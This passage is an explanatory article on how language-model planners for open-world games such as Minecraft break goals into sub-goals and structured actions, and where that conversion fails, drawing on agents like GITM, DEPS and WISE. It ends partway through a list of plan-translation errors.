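# How language-model plans become executable actions in open-world games, and where the conversion fails

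## Open-world games and the layers between a goal and a key press

An open-world game is a video game that puts the player in a large territory and lets them choose what to do and in which order. Large language models can write reasonable plans for such games because players have posted many guides online. But a plan is text, and the game accepts only key presses, mouse movements or calls to a programming interface. Software converts the plan into these inputs in stages, and each stage can fail in its own way.

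Most research on those stages uses Minecraft, a building and survival game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents running on a Google DeepMind model finished the game in October 2026 by defeating the Ender Dragon, its final opponent. So the question now is how well each conversion from words to inputs works.

### Minecraft and the diamond task

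Minecraft shows the player a three-dimensional world of one-metre blocks in first person. The player can break blocks, carry them and place them elsewhere. The game generates a random world for each new start, so forests, deserts, caves and ores are in different places each time, and a route memorised in one world doesn't work in the next. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) counts about 30 kinds of creature and more than 350 recipes for making items from other items.

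The recipes make some items prerequisites for others. Mining stone by hand yields nothing, so the player needs a wooden pickaxe, made from planks and sticks, which come from logs. Iron ore requires a stone pickaxe or better, and diamond requires an iron one. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, count 371 distinct items and estimate that one player would need several hundred hours to work through the whole hierarchy. Survival mode, the usual way to play, sets no task, so a player may instead farm, build a house or hunt for the dragon.

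The player sees only the part of the world in front of them, and rock hides the ore behind it. Diamonds lie deep underground and, by Guss and colleagues' figures, are two to ten times rarer than other ores, so players have to dig for them without knowing where they are. Zombies come out at night, lava lies at the depths where diamonds occur, and a player can also drown or fall. A player who dies drops everything they were carrying and starts again near the original starting point. Events like these can make a plan impossible within minutes, even if it was right at the start.

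The game advances 20 steps a second, and researchers measure time in those steps. Getting a diamond pickaxe usually takes a proficient human more than 24,000 steps, or 20 minutes.

Guss and colleagues turned part of the item hierarchy into the field's standard test, ObtainDiamond. The agent starts at a random place in a random world with an empty inventory. The attempt ends when it obtains a diamond, dies or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes. A reward for the diamond alone would give a learning system almost no feedback, so the agent also scores points for the first log (1), planks (2), stick (4), crafting table (4), wooden pickaxe (8), stone (16), furnace (32), stone pickaxe (32), iron ore (64), iron ingot (128) and iron pickaxe (256). The diamond is worth 1,024 points, about two thirds of the total. The *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement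 Learning* (2020) reports that no team obtained a diamond in the first competition.

Later groups changed the task's rules. Hafner and colleagues allowed 36,000 steps, while other groups allow 12,000. By playing the task themselves, Hafner and colleagues also found that the original version ended as soon as the diamond ore broke, often before the agent had picked up the diamond and earned the reward, so they removed that rule. Success rates on "the diamond task" from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

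### What an agent can see and do

The strictest setup gives the agent the same kind of view and controls as a human player. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) fed their model the game's picture, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which they could still make out the menus. The model output 20 on-off inputs and mouse movements. The W key walks forward, the left mouse button hits things, the E key opens the inventory, and the number keys pick which item to hold. Moving the mouse turns the character's head or, when a menu is open, moves the cursor. Crafting means opening a grid and dragging each ingredient to its slot. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive steps of hitting, even when the agent already faces the tree. Baker and colleagues put the chance of doing this by random pressing at one in 2^60, roughly one in a billion billion.

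Many agents that work from pixels avoid some of this difficulty. In the 2019 competition and in Hafner and colleagues' experiments, the agent saw a 64 by 64 image but also received its inventory as numbers, and it could craft an item with a single action instead of opening a menu and dragging items. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random has trouble holding a key down.

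Two pieces of software go further and supply the state of the game as data. *MineDojo* (2022) is a simulator with thousands of tasks stated in plain language, and it comes with a collection of YouTube videos, wiki pages and Reddit posts about the game. A program running in it can read the agent's location, the blocks in a grid around it, and the results of simulated lidar, which sends out rays and reports what they hit. The program can order the character to move, jump, turn or click, and can craft an item with one call. Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library, needs neither screen nor keyboard. A program using it reads the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and orders actions such as walking to a point, digging a block, crafting or attacking. Mineflayer supplies no strategy, so the agents in Faldor and colleagues' run had to decide what to do and in what order.

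The choice of environment largely determines what a result shows. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, observe that a high-level interface already contains knowledge that an agent using the keyboard has to learn, such as which actions are legal and how to get from one place to another. Hafner and colleagues had made a similar point about Voyager, an early program-writing agent. Voyager got about as far up the item hierarchy as their own system, but it relied on Mineflayer, a layer that people had engineered specifically for Minecraft. Obtaining a diamond through Mineflayer is good evidence that an agent can plan and program, but much weaker evidence that it can see and steer.

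### Five layers, from a request to a key

Suppose a user asks an agent to "get a wooden pickaxe" while the agent is standing in a forest with an empty inventory. Five layers separate the request from the game.

| Layer | What it is | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome the user asks for, in words or as an item and a quantity | "get a wooden pickaxe", or wooden_pickaxe: 1 |
| Sub-goal | An intermediate outcome that must hold before the agent can reach the goal | own three logs; own a crafting table; own three planks and two sticks |
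| Structured action | A named action with typed arguments that a program can parse | mine(log, none), then later craft(wooden_pickaxe, {planks: 3, stick: 2}, crafting_table) |
| Primitive | The routine in the game layer that carries out a structured action without consulting the planner | find the nearest visible log, walk up to it, face it, hit it until it breaks, pick up what falls |
| Native action | The lowest input the game accepts: a key press, a mouse movement or a single game API call | hold W; move the mouse left; hold the left button for 60 steps |

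The planner, the language model that chooses sub-goals and actions, starts from the recipe, which calls for three planks, two sticks and a crafting table. The agent has none of these, so each becomes a sub-goal, and all of them require wood. One log makes four planks, a crafting table uses four planks, and two planks make four sticks. The agent therefore needs nine planks in total, which takes three logs.

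Next the planner has to write each step in a form that a program can read, such as mine(log, none), where the first slot holds the thing to mine and the second the tool, here none. An ordinary program can't act on "Chop some wood" because the phrase doesn't specify how much wood to chop or whether to fetch an axe first. Each action also has preconditions, facts that must be true in the game for it to succeed. The last craft action fails if the planks, the sticks or the crafting table is missing, even if it looked sensible when the planner wrote it.

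The planner has still not specified a particular tree. Choosing one is part of grounding, which means tying the words of a plan to particular objects, places and possible actions in the current game state. In this example, the primitive does this by choosing the nearest log the agent can see. It also finds a path to the log and detects when the block has broken. The language model receives none of this information unless something fails. What it receives then depends on the interface, meaning everything the planner can call and everything it gets back.

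The lowest layer is the inputs themselves, which depend on the environment. With a keyboard and mouse, the agent crafts the pickaxe by placing the table on the ground, opening it and dragging five items into the right pattern. Through Mineflayer or MineDojo, one call does the same job. The layers keep the same order, but the lowest one is more abstract, so less work is needed to turn the plan into actions.

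The contractors whom Baker and colleagues hired to play the game took a median of 1.2 minutes, or 1,390 consecutive actions, to make wooden tools. A four-word request therefore turns into about 1,400 inputs, and the layers between the request and the keyboard have to supply everything the request leaves out.

Few systems keep all five layers as separate parts. In some, the language model writes a program that covers everything from sub-goals to individual game calls. Others skip structured actions and pass a sub-goal in words to a controller, a learned policy that turns an instruction and recent observations into native actions. A few models output key presses directly. Every design still involves deciding which item to get first, which tree to cut and how long to hold the button, even when one component makes all three decisions.

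### Why designers split the work

Before language models, researchers mostly tried to do without the middle layers by training a single neural network to choose the next input from the screen image. The network learned by imitating recorded human play, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), or by both.

The first is VPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Many Minecraft videos are available online, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while their inputs were recorded, and trained a model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the keys from the video. That model then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a network with half a billion parameters learned from the labelled video to predict what a player would press next. Training this network took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. It made 0.19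 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

Baker and colleagues then trained the network further to imitate videos of the game's opening minutes, and followed this with reinforcement learning over about 1.3 million ten-minute attempts, equal to more than 20 years of play at normal speed. The resulting network found diamonds in almost 20% of attempts and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal found diamonds in 15% of attempts and made the pickaxe in 12%. A network trained by reinforcement learning from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably.

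DreamerV3 (Hafner et al.) needed no human play. It learned a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do after each action, and practised inside those predictions. Training took 100 million steps and nine days on one graphics processor. Every agent found at least one diamond during training, making DreamerV3 the first system to find diamonds from scratch. Even at the end of training, though, agents found diamonds in only 0.4% of attempts.

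Both networks needed a lot of computation, and neither took requests as input. DreamerV3 learned from rewards for the twelve items on the way to a diamond, and would have needed other rewards and more training to learn to get a bed. Baker and colleagues write of VPT that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks", and their early attempts to steer it with video captions had a weak effect. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which describes a layered agent called GITM, makes the broader criticism that the goal is fixed in the trained weights, so it is hard to give the agent a different target item. The paper argues for a rival design, and its criticism applies only to networks that take no instruction as input. STEVE-1, a controller from 2023, added instructions as an input to a pretrained model of this kind, though it followed only short ones.

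Work on direct control has continued. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first to reach diamonds after training only on recorded data. The paper still lists language understanding and the automatic discovery of goals to break up long tasks as future additions.

Language models had the opposite problem. Wikis and forums spell out the recipes and tricks, and a model trained on internet text could recite many of them and put them in order, but it could not find a tree on a screen or walk to it. It was also slow. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 test, on games other than Minecraft, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response. Minecraft would run 380 steps in that time, enough for a zombie to cross a clearing. The obvious remedy was to have the language model periodically choose what to get next and leave the steps in between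 to something faster, either a hand-written routine or a learned controller.

That arrangement made it possible to request a new item by typing its name, but it also introduced conversions that can fail. Luo and colleagues point out that a planner can correctly put collecting wood before making the tool while the system still fails to identify the tree, reach it, or recognise that it already has enough wood.

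## Breaking a goal into ordered sub-goals

A sub-goal is a state of the game, such as "the agent owns a stone pickaxe", whereas an action is something the agent does. A program can check a sub-goal against the inventory without knowing how the agent reached it, and the agent can skip any sub-goal it has already met. One sub-goal may take several actions. To own iron ore, for example, an agent has to find some, walk up to it and mine it.

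Sub-goal names in research papers often blur the difference between actions and states. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The planner's sub-goals have names that sound like actions, such as collect_wood and place_table, but the software treats them as states. It compares the agent's observations before and after each step and marks collect_wood as complete only when the change matches the effect recorded for that sub-goal.

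### From a recipe down to raw materials

GITM, the layered agent by Zhu and colleagues, writes every goal in the same five fields: object, count, material, tool and info. For a wooden pickaxe, the object is wooden_pickaxe, the count is 1, the material is three planks and two sticks, the tool is a crafting table, and the info is a short note on the recipe. For iron ore, the material field is empty, the tool is a stone pickaxe, and the info field contains a note that the ore is most common around level 53 and that a wooden or gold pickaxe yields nothing.

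The language model, GPT-3.5, fills in these fields with help from GITM's library, which contains the game's recipes, each written as a sentence, and Minecraft Wiki paragraphs with words such as "obtaining" or "mining" in them. For each goal, a program fetches the closest entries by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The prompt requires the model to rely on those entries, keep its notes to three sentences at most, and name only the most basic tool if several would work. Without the last rule, the model could name an iron pickaxe as the tool for mining stone, and the agent would never start, because making an iron pickaxe requires stone.

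GITM then applies the same procedure to every material and tool in the answer, until it reaches items such as logs, which require nothing. This produces a tree with the requested item at the root. GITM works through the tree in post-order, finishing everything below an item before attempting the item itself. It passes the sub-goals one at a time to a second language-model prompt that chooses actions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, adding the decomposition alone raised the share of runs that reached a stone pickaxe from 5% to 67.5%.

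### The tree for one iron pickaxe

An iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots and two sticks. The table follows each requirement down to the logs.

| Sub-goal | Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 3 iron ingots and 2 sticks, at a crafting table |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 3 iron ore, in a furnace |
| Furnace | 1 | 8 cobblestone, at a crafting table |
| Iron ore | 3 | mining with a stone pickaxe |
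| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 3 cobblestone and 2 sticks, at a crafting table |
| Cobblestone | 11 | mining stone with a wooden pickaxe |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 3 planks and 2 sticks, at a crafting table |
| Crafting table | 1 | 4 planks |
| Stick | 6 | 4 planks, which make 8 sticks |
| Planks | 11 | 3 logs, which make 12 planks |
| Log | 3 | chopping trees by hand |

The agent needs eleven cobblestone, eight for the furnace and three for the stone pickaxe, and six sticks, two for each of the three pickaxes. A post-order traversal turns the tree into a sequence by listing each item after the things it requires. Leaving out repeats, the agent gets logs, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, ingots and finally the iron pickaxe.

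Counting repeated items separately inflates the quantities. In the full tree, the wooden pickaxe appears once under the stone pickaxe's cobblestone and again under the furnace's, and the crafting table appears five times. A program that gathered wood separately for every branch would collect 11 logs. If it made each tool only once but still rounded up to a whole log for each batch of sticks and planks, it would collect five. If it added up all the wood needed before rounding, it would collect three.

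Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), who built the DEPS agent, note in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* that an agent that gathers more than it needs can run out of time before it finishes the plan.

An agent can avoid much of this waste by checking its inventory before each sub-goal, and GITM's planner does receive the inventory. But the check must also account for what each craft uses up. Suppose an agent is making only the wooden pickaxe and treats each entry in the tree as an amount to own at that moment. It turns one log into four planks, which covers the three it needs, then uses two planks to make sticks. For the crafting table, it fetches another log, which brings it to six planks, and uses four. That leaves two planks, one fewer than the pickaxe requires. The agent reached every sub-goal, but making the sticks and the table undid the sub-goal of owning three planks.

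The pooled count also omits furnace fuel, which has no field in GITM's goal format. After all the crafting in the table, the agent has one plank and two sticks left over. According to the fuel list on Fandom, a host for wikis written by players, a plank smelts 1.5 items and a stick smelts 0.5. The leftovers can therefore smelt only 2.5 items, but the agent needs three ingots. A fourth log would cover the shortage, as would a piece of coal, which smelts eight items. The agent could also burn its old wooden pickaxe, which smelts one item and is no longer needed once the agent has a stone one.

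The model could list the fuel in the material or info field, but the format doesn't prompt it to. A smelting action without a fuel argument has the same gap. If the plan omits fuel, the agent may be underground with three pieces of ore and no tree nearby when it finds that it needs some.

### Choosing between sub-goals that are both open

A dependency tree fixes only part of the order. An agent with a stone pickaxe can look for coal or iron ore first, because neither depends on the other. Some items also have several possible sources. Meat can come from a sheep, a cow or a pig, and a log from any kind of tree. The recipes don't specify which source to use, and the best one depends on where the agent is standing.

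DEPS makes the choice with a trained selector. In DEPS, a language model writes the plan and a learned controller carries out each sub-goal. The selector looks only at sub-goals whose preconditions already hold. For each one it estimates the horizon, meaning the number of game steps the agent still needs to complete that sub-goal from its current position. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to make this estimate from recordings of agents completing the same goals. If h(g) is the network's estimate for sub-goal g, the selector picks g with probability

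exp(−h(g)) / Σ exp(−h(g′)),

where the sum runs over all the open sub-goals. With estimates of 1 and 2, the nearer sub-goal gets a probability of about 73%.

A network trained on completion times can learn to allow for obstacles between the agent and its target. A simpler method would choose the sub-goal whose text best matches the picture on the screen. Wang and colleagues argue that this method would give "chop a tree" a high score for an oak across a canyon, although the agent would need a long time to reach it.

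DEPS was tested on 71 Minecraft tasks, with 30 runs of each. Adding its selector, which chooses the order of sub-goals, raised the average success rate from 39.36% to 48.56%. The gain was proportionally largest for a group of iron items such as minecarts and hoppers, where success rose from 4.60% to 12.56%. Order probably matters most for these items because long plans have more sub-goals open at once and leave less time for walking back and forth. In a separate test, the agent had to complete two, three or four sub-goals in any order, and the selector beat a fixed order by 22.3, 29.2 and 32.6 points respectively. On the diamond task, success rose only from 0.50% to 0.59%, which is too small to mean much.

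The selector works from what the agent can see now and from the choices already in the plan. WISE, the agent that Cheng and Chen (2026), in *WISE*, describe, also uses what it has seen earlier, and can bring a later task forward when it comes across something useful. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, goes through selected frames from the agent's play and records what each object is good for. A sighting of a cow, for example, gets a link to beef. A scheduler then scores every task in the queue:

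priority = 0.3 × U + 0.5 × A + 0.2 × (1 − N)

U is the task's place in the original queue, from 1 for the first task to 0 for the last. A is 1 if the agent remembers seeing something useful for the task, and 0 otherwise. N is the distance to that thing, scaled so that 1 is far away. If the agent remembers nothing useful, N is 1.

Suppose the queue is water, logs, beef, and the agent has seen neither water nor trees. Water scores 0.30 and logs 0.15. Then a cow appears close by, with N at 0.1. Beef scores 0 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68 and moves to the front. The agent kills the cow and goes back to looking for water.

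The weights also limit how much distance can change the order of tasks. If the agent remembers a pond, the water task scores at least 0.8 however far away the pond is. Beef, last in the queue, can never score more than 0.7, so the agent would go for water first even with a cow right next to it.

Cheng and Chen compared WISE with MrSteve, an earlier agent that also remembers places but always follows the queue. On a task with three resources to collect in any order, WISE succeeded in 77% of attempts and MrSteve in 33%. Successful runs took an average of 4,620 steps with WISE and 8,040 with MrSteve. Without its scheduler, WISE still succeeded in 62% of attempts. When Cheng and Chen removed the whole record of objects and their uses, so that WISE could only match stored images to the task, its success rate fell to 31%. A version that kept the names of objects but not their links to tasks reached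 56%. The record therefore mattered more than the scheduler's reordering, although the scheduler also relies on those links. All of these runs used a single fixed map, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to other worlds.

The tasks in that test were also independent of each other, and the priority formula has no term for preconditions. If the goal were an iron pickaxe, the scheduler could send an agent with bare hands to the nearest iron ore. To avoid this, an agent would have to combine the scheduler with a tree and score only the sub-goals whose preconditions are met, as DEPS does.

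### Wrong dependencies and unreachable sub-goals

Neither method can repair a bad list of sub-goals. A common fault is that the plan omits or misstates a prerequisite. In a worked example from DEPS's prompt, the first plan for a stone sword tells the agent to mine cobblestone without a tool, which fails. The second plan adds a wooden pickaxe but omits the crafting table, so it fails too, and only the third works. An agent that discovers missing prerequisites by failing usually finds them one at a time.

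A plan can also contain a sub-goal that sounds right but that the agent can't reach, because either the game's rules or the agent's surroundings prevent it. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard language-model planners often invent changes of state that the environment doesn't allow. Wang and colleagues give an example where the surroundings are the obstacle. Players usually make a bed with wool from sheep, but if there is no sheep or village within three minutes' walk, the agent does better to kill spiders and make wool from their string.

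The GITM agent succeeded in every attempt to make a birch, spruce or acacia boat, but in only 10% of its attempts to make a jungle boat. The recipe trees for these boats have the same shape and differ only in the type of wood. Zhu and colleagues attribute gaps like this in their results to biomes, the game's climate zones, since some materials occur only in certain ones. A recipe tree includes the jungle wood needed for a jungle boat, but not the distance to the nearest jungle.

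*LLMV-AgE* (2025) proposes checking separately whether a sub-goal makes sense and whether the environment permits it. Fan and colleagues tried to prevent both faults by giving the planner a correct graph of the game's dependencies. Before play, they had a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, read the paper that introduced Crafter and part of the game's code, and extract 22 sub-goals with their preconditions and effects. They then linked the sub-goals into a graph. Some links require every prerequisite, as when a wooden sword requires both wood and a table. Others require only one of several, as when a wooden, stone or iron sword helps against a zombie. They compared the links with the game's rules and found that they agreed.

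During play, a smaller model proposes three plans of three sub-goals each. A second prompt criticises and ranks them against the graph, and a third rewrites the best plan if the critique calls for changes. An agent trained by reinforcement learning then tries to follow the plan and receives a small extra reward the first time it completes each sub-goal. The graph also records how often the agent has succeeded at each sub-goal, so the planner can favour those the agent can already complete.

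Crafter has 22 achievements. Its standard score is the geometric mean of their success rates, which rewards some success at many achievements over high success at a few. These are the results after one million training steps:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 17.6 |
| Ordinary text passages in place of the graph and the notes on objects | 15.8 |
| No graph | 14.8 |
| Neither graph nor notes on objects | 13.1 |
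| Comparable reinforcement learning agent with no language model | 14.9 |

Comparison with the bottom row shows that, without the graph, the language model's plans brought no measurable benefit over having no planner. Without any information about the game, the planner may even have lowered the score, but repeated runs of those two versions varied by 1.4 to 1.8 points, so the gap could be chance. With the graph, the agent was the only one in the comparison that made an iron pickaxe or an iron sword within a million steps. Its score also stayed about the same when Fan and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter planner with models of 32 and 235 billion parameters, while two rival planners without such a graph improved with larger models. The graph seems to have supplied knowledge that the rivals had to get from a larger model.

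A model can fail to apply the right graph even when it is in the prompt. In one of Fan and colleagues' transcripts, the critic writes that the agent can't fight a zombie because it has no sword, then writes in the same sentence that a wooden sword is in the inventory. It then ranks a plan for making stone tools first, writes that this plan lacks a table, and concludes that no changes are necessary.

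Rewriting a plan can also introduce errors. In a version where the third prompt always ran, the model was given a correct plan to place a table, collect stone, and then make a stone pickaxe. It replaced the table with a furnace, so the pickaxe could no longer be made.

The graph also omits quantities. It shows that a furnace requires stone but not how much, so in another transcript the critic could only warn that the agent might not have enough. Fan and colleagues' agent learned the amounts through practice, gathering two pieces of wood for the table and one more for the pickaxe. GITM takes the amounts from recipes, which works only where recipes exist.

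Fan and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs detailed information in advance. Other agents start with a rough set of dependencies and correct it from their own successes and failures.

### Goals that aren't items

GITM's agent obtained each of 262 items at least once, but this doesn't show that a dependency tree is all a planner needs, mainly because every goal was an item. Zhu and colleagues also left out items that an agent could get only by trading with villagers, opening treasure chests, finding special structures or using a particular enchantment.

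"Survive the night" names no item or quantity, and no recipe describes it. A planner can replace it with an item such as a bed, but an agent carrying a bed can still die. The agent has to reach a safe place before the monsters arrive and stay there until morning. A sub-goal tree cannot represent either requirement, because it contains no deadlines and treats a sub-goal as finished once it has been true. A single opening in a wall can make the place unsafe again before morning.

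Alternatives are easier to add. In one of Wang and colleagues' illustrations, DEPS has the goal of surviving a night and can either sleep in a bed or dig down into the ground. The selector chooses the bed because the agent is near a village that has some. As before, it is choosing between open sub-goals, but here it needs no recipe. The choice still depends on someone knowing that both options keep an agent safe. All 71 tasks in the DEPS tests involve obtaining items, so the success rates don't measure how well it plans for surviving a night.

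Zhu and colleagues also demonstrate GITM building a shelter with farmland, to protect the agent at night and to feed it. The agent places the blocks from a blueprint prepared in advance. A dependency tree is useful for working out which materials the blueprint requires, but it does not decide that the agent should respond to nightfall by building a shelter, or what shape the shelter should have. The demonstration shows that the agent can build the shelter, but it does not include a survival rate, so it is unclear how often the shelter keeps the agent alive.

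One of the achievements in Crafter is waking up. The corresponding node in Fan and colleagues' graph, "sleep", has no prerequisites, so the graph leaves out anything the agent must do to stay safe while asleep. Their agent had the highest success rate on every achievement except waking up and collecting a sapling. This is weak evidence against the graph, because the shortfall on waking up was only 1.2% and a sapling is an ordinary item.

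Plans for items have a milder version of the same problem. Pickaxes wear out with use, and Wang and colleagues note that diamonds are so rare that one iron pickaxe typically breaks before the agent finds any. An agent that has already completed the sub-goal "own an iron pickaxe" may therefore have to make another, which takes three more ingots, two more sticks and more fuel.

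## What a step must contain before a program can execute it

A program can check whether a sub-goal such as "own one iron ore" has been met, but it cannot execute it. To reach that goal, the planner has to write structured actions, such as mine(iron_ore, stone_pickaxe). The program can then look up each action's name, read its arguments and start the matching routine.

### Name, arguments, preconditions and effects

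The standard notation for such actions is much older than language models. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program for a robot that moves between places and pushes boxes. The program represents each robot action as an operator with a name, parameters, preconditions, and effects. The effects consist of an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that stop being true.

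In this notation, crafting a wooden pickaxe looks like this:

```
craft(wooden_pickaxe)
  preconditions: planks ≥ 3, stick ≥ 2, crafting_table ≥ 1
  delete:        3 planks, 2 sticks
  add:           1 wooden_pickaxe
```

STRIPS itself works with facts that are either true or false, so the quantities here are an extension. If s is the set of facts that hold now, the planner can use an action only when s satisfies its preconditions, and the state afterwards is

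s′ = (s − delete) ∪ add.

An agent with five planks, two sticks and a crafting table therefore ends up with two planks, the table and a pickaxe. The table remains because it is a precondition but isn't on the delete list. A planner that tracked delete lists would also avoid the mistake described earlier, in which making the crafting table used up planks that the pickaxe needed.

The formula leaves every other fact unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes chose this rule to avoid listing everything an action doesn't affect, for example that a box stays where it is when the robot walks across the room. In Minecraft the rule is only an approximation, because night falls and zombies move whatever the agent does.

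Nilsson and Fikes also separated an operator from the routine that carries it out. The planner applies operators to its model of the world while it searches for a plan, and only the routine moves the robot. Structured actions and primitives differ in the same way. The planner writes mine(iron_ore, stone_pickaxe), and the primitive breaks the block.

Language-model agents rarely write out all the parts formally. In DEPS, the planner writes lines such as craft(obj={"stick": 4}, materials={"planks": 2}, tool=None). The materials argument is both precondition and delete list, and obj is the add list. In GITM, the preconditions and effects are English sentences in the planner's prompt, for example that crafting consumes the materials. The language model has to apply them itself, whereas STRIPS used a theorem prover to check whether a precondition held.

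*MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller record for its Minecraft companion. Each step has a name, the steps it depends on, its required parameters, a question to ask the player if a parameter is missing, and a test for success. With OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) as planner, 71 of 216 steps still failed. The causes included faulty code, mishandled tools and navigation problems, so a complete record doesn't guarantee that a step will work.

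### How GITM got its nine actions

A designer also has to decide which actions to include. Zhu and colleagues derived GITM's list from MineDojo's 3,141 tasks. They asked GPT-3.5 to break each task into a two-level tree, with one line per step and basic, easily executed actions at the bottom.

A second prompt turned each bottom line into one or more tuples of the form (verb, object, tools, materials), with None in any slot the action didn't need. A line such as "Mine iron ore with a stone pickaxe" would become (mine, iron ore, stone pickaxe, None). Zhu and colleagues then kept the frequent actions and merged those that did similar things, which left nine:

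| Action | Arguments | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| equip | object | Puts on armour or takes a tool or weapon in hand |
| explore | object, strategy | Moves around until the object is in sight |
| approach | object | Walks up to a visible object |
| mine/attack | object, tool | Breaks a block or kills a creature within reach |
| dig_down | level, tool | Digs down to a given level |
| go_up | tool | Returns to the surface |
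| build | blueprint | Places blocks according to a prepared design |
| craft/smelt | object, materials, tool | Makes an item from other items |
| apply | object, tool | Uses a tool on something, such as a bucket on water |

The planner's prompt contains a slightly different version. It lists mine and attack separately, leaves out build, and handles smelting through craft, with a furnace as the tool. It also specifies the type of value each argument accepts. The object is a text string for explore, a whole number for digdown, and, for craft, a dictionary that pairs an item's name with a quantity.

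Argument types don't fully specify a step. According to its description, `mine` can take several blocks at once, but both of its arguments are strings and neither holds the number of blocks. The `strategy` argument of `explore` is also a string, and the prompt doesn't list the strategies the model can choose from.

Choosing actions by frequency also limits what the agent can do, because the list omits rare verbs. No action on the list lets the agent trade with villagers. The tests left out items that require trading, so GITM's success rates don't measure the effect of this gap.

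### The action list for iron ore

GITM's planner replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The reply has three fields: an explanation of the last failure, if there was one, a few sentences of reasoning, and the list of actions. Each action has a name, its arguments (args) and the result the model expects. For an agent on the surface with a stone pickaxe, a reply to the goal "obtain 1 iron ore" could look like this:

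```json
{
  "explanation": null,
  "thoughts": "Iron ore is most common around level 53 and requires a stone pickaxe, which is in the inventory.",
  "action list": [
    {"name": "digdown",
     "args": {"object": 53, "tool": "stone_pickaxe"},
     "expectation": "The agent is underground at level 53."},
    {"name": "explore",
     "args": {"object": "iron_ore", "strategy": "tunnel"},
     "expectation": "Iron ore is visible."},
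    {"name": "approach",
     "args": {"object": "iron_ore"},
     "expectation": "Iron ore is within reach."},
    {"name": "mine",
     "args": {"object": "iron_ore", "tool": "stone_pickaxe"},
     "expectation": "The inventory contains 1 iron ore."}
  ]
}
```

The order follows from the preconditions and effects:

| Action | What must hold before | What holds after |
|---|---|---|
| digdown | The stone pickaxe is in the inventory | The agent is at level 53 |
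| explore | Nothing further | Iron ore is visible |
| approach | Iron ore is visible | Iron ore is within reach |
| mine | Iron ore is within reach and the stone pickaxe is in the inventory | The inventory has one more iron ore |

The `approach` action requires the result of `explore`, and `mine` requires the result of `approach`. But `explore` doesn't require `digdown`, because it can start at any level. Digging down first only improves the chance of finding ore, so the level has to come from knowledge about the game rather than from the preconditions.

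The expectation field makes the model state an effect for each action, as an add list would, but in free text. A program can compare the inventory before and after an action, but it can't directly test a sentence such as "Iron ore is visible." Only another language model or a person can check that. GITM runs the actions in order and stops at the first failure, then gives the planner the error message and asks for a new list.

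### How much one action should cover

Zhu and colleagues wanted actions that were neither too broad nor too specific. They tried different depths for the task trees, settled on two levels, and did not split attack and build into shorter movements.

Other agents divide the work between planner and controller differently. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives its planner only three verbs: mine, craft and smelt. Getting iron ore is then a single step, made up of a verb, a quantity and an item, and the controller handles everything from finding the ore to breaking it. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that covers several video games, lies between the two. Its exploreUntil call moves the agent in one direction until a condition holds, and its mineBlock call takes a block name and a count and searches within 32 blocks, so getting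 iron ore takes two calls. Orak's smelting call also has an argument for the fuel, which GITM's craft lacks.

A step is too coarse when the layer below can't carry it out. Lee and colleagues tested a planner that always produced correct plans, with the learned controller STEVE-1 executing them in the unmodified game. This combination obtained iron items in 27% of attempts and diamond or gold items in none. When they made ores easier to find, the success rate of their own planner, working from a correct dependency graph, rose from 24% to 83% on iron items. "Mine iron ore" was a correct step in both settings, but in ordinary worlds it often required more searching than the controller could manage.

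Finer steps give the planner more chances to make a mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawless plan becomes less likely as it gets longer, and that getting a diamond takes at least 13 sub-goals in the right order. If the planner got each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would write a flawless 13-step plan about 77% of the time. If every sub-goal took four actions, the plan would have 52 steps and the chance would fall to about 35%. If each step were a single input, the chance of a flawless plan for making wooden tools, which took human players 1,390 actions, would be practically zero.

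These figures exaggerate the effect because real planners can correct some errors along the way. Long plans are also brittle because more of the world can change before the agent reaches the last step. If a cow has pushed the agent aside, "turn left 15 degrees" is useless, but approach(iron_ore) still works because it names the target without fixing the route.

### Turning free text into a legal action

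GITM prompts the model to stay within the list. Two approaches from 2022, both from household settings, instead used software to guarantee that every step was a legal action.

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, worked with VirtualHome, a simulated house with 42 basic actions. They found that plans in free text failed to translate for three kinds of reason:

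- **Form:** "I first walk to the bedroom" doesn't fit the pattern "walk to" plus a place.
- **Vocabulary:** in "microwave the chocolate milk", the simulator recognises neither the verb nor the object.
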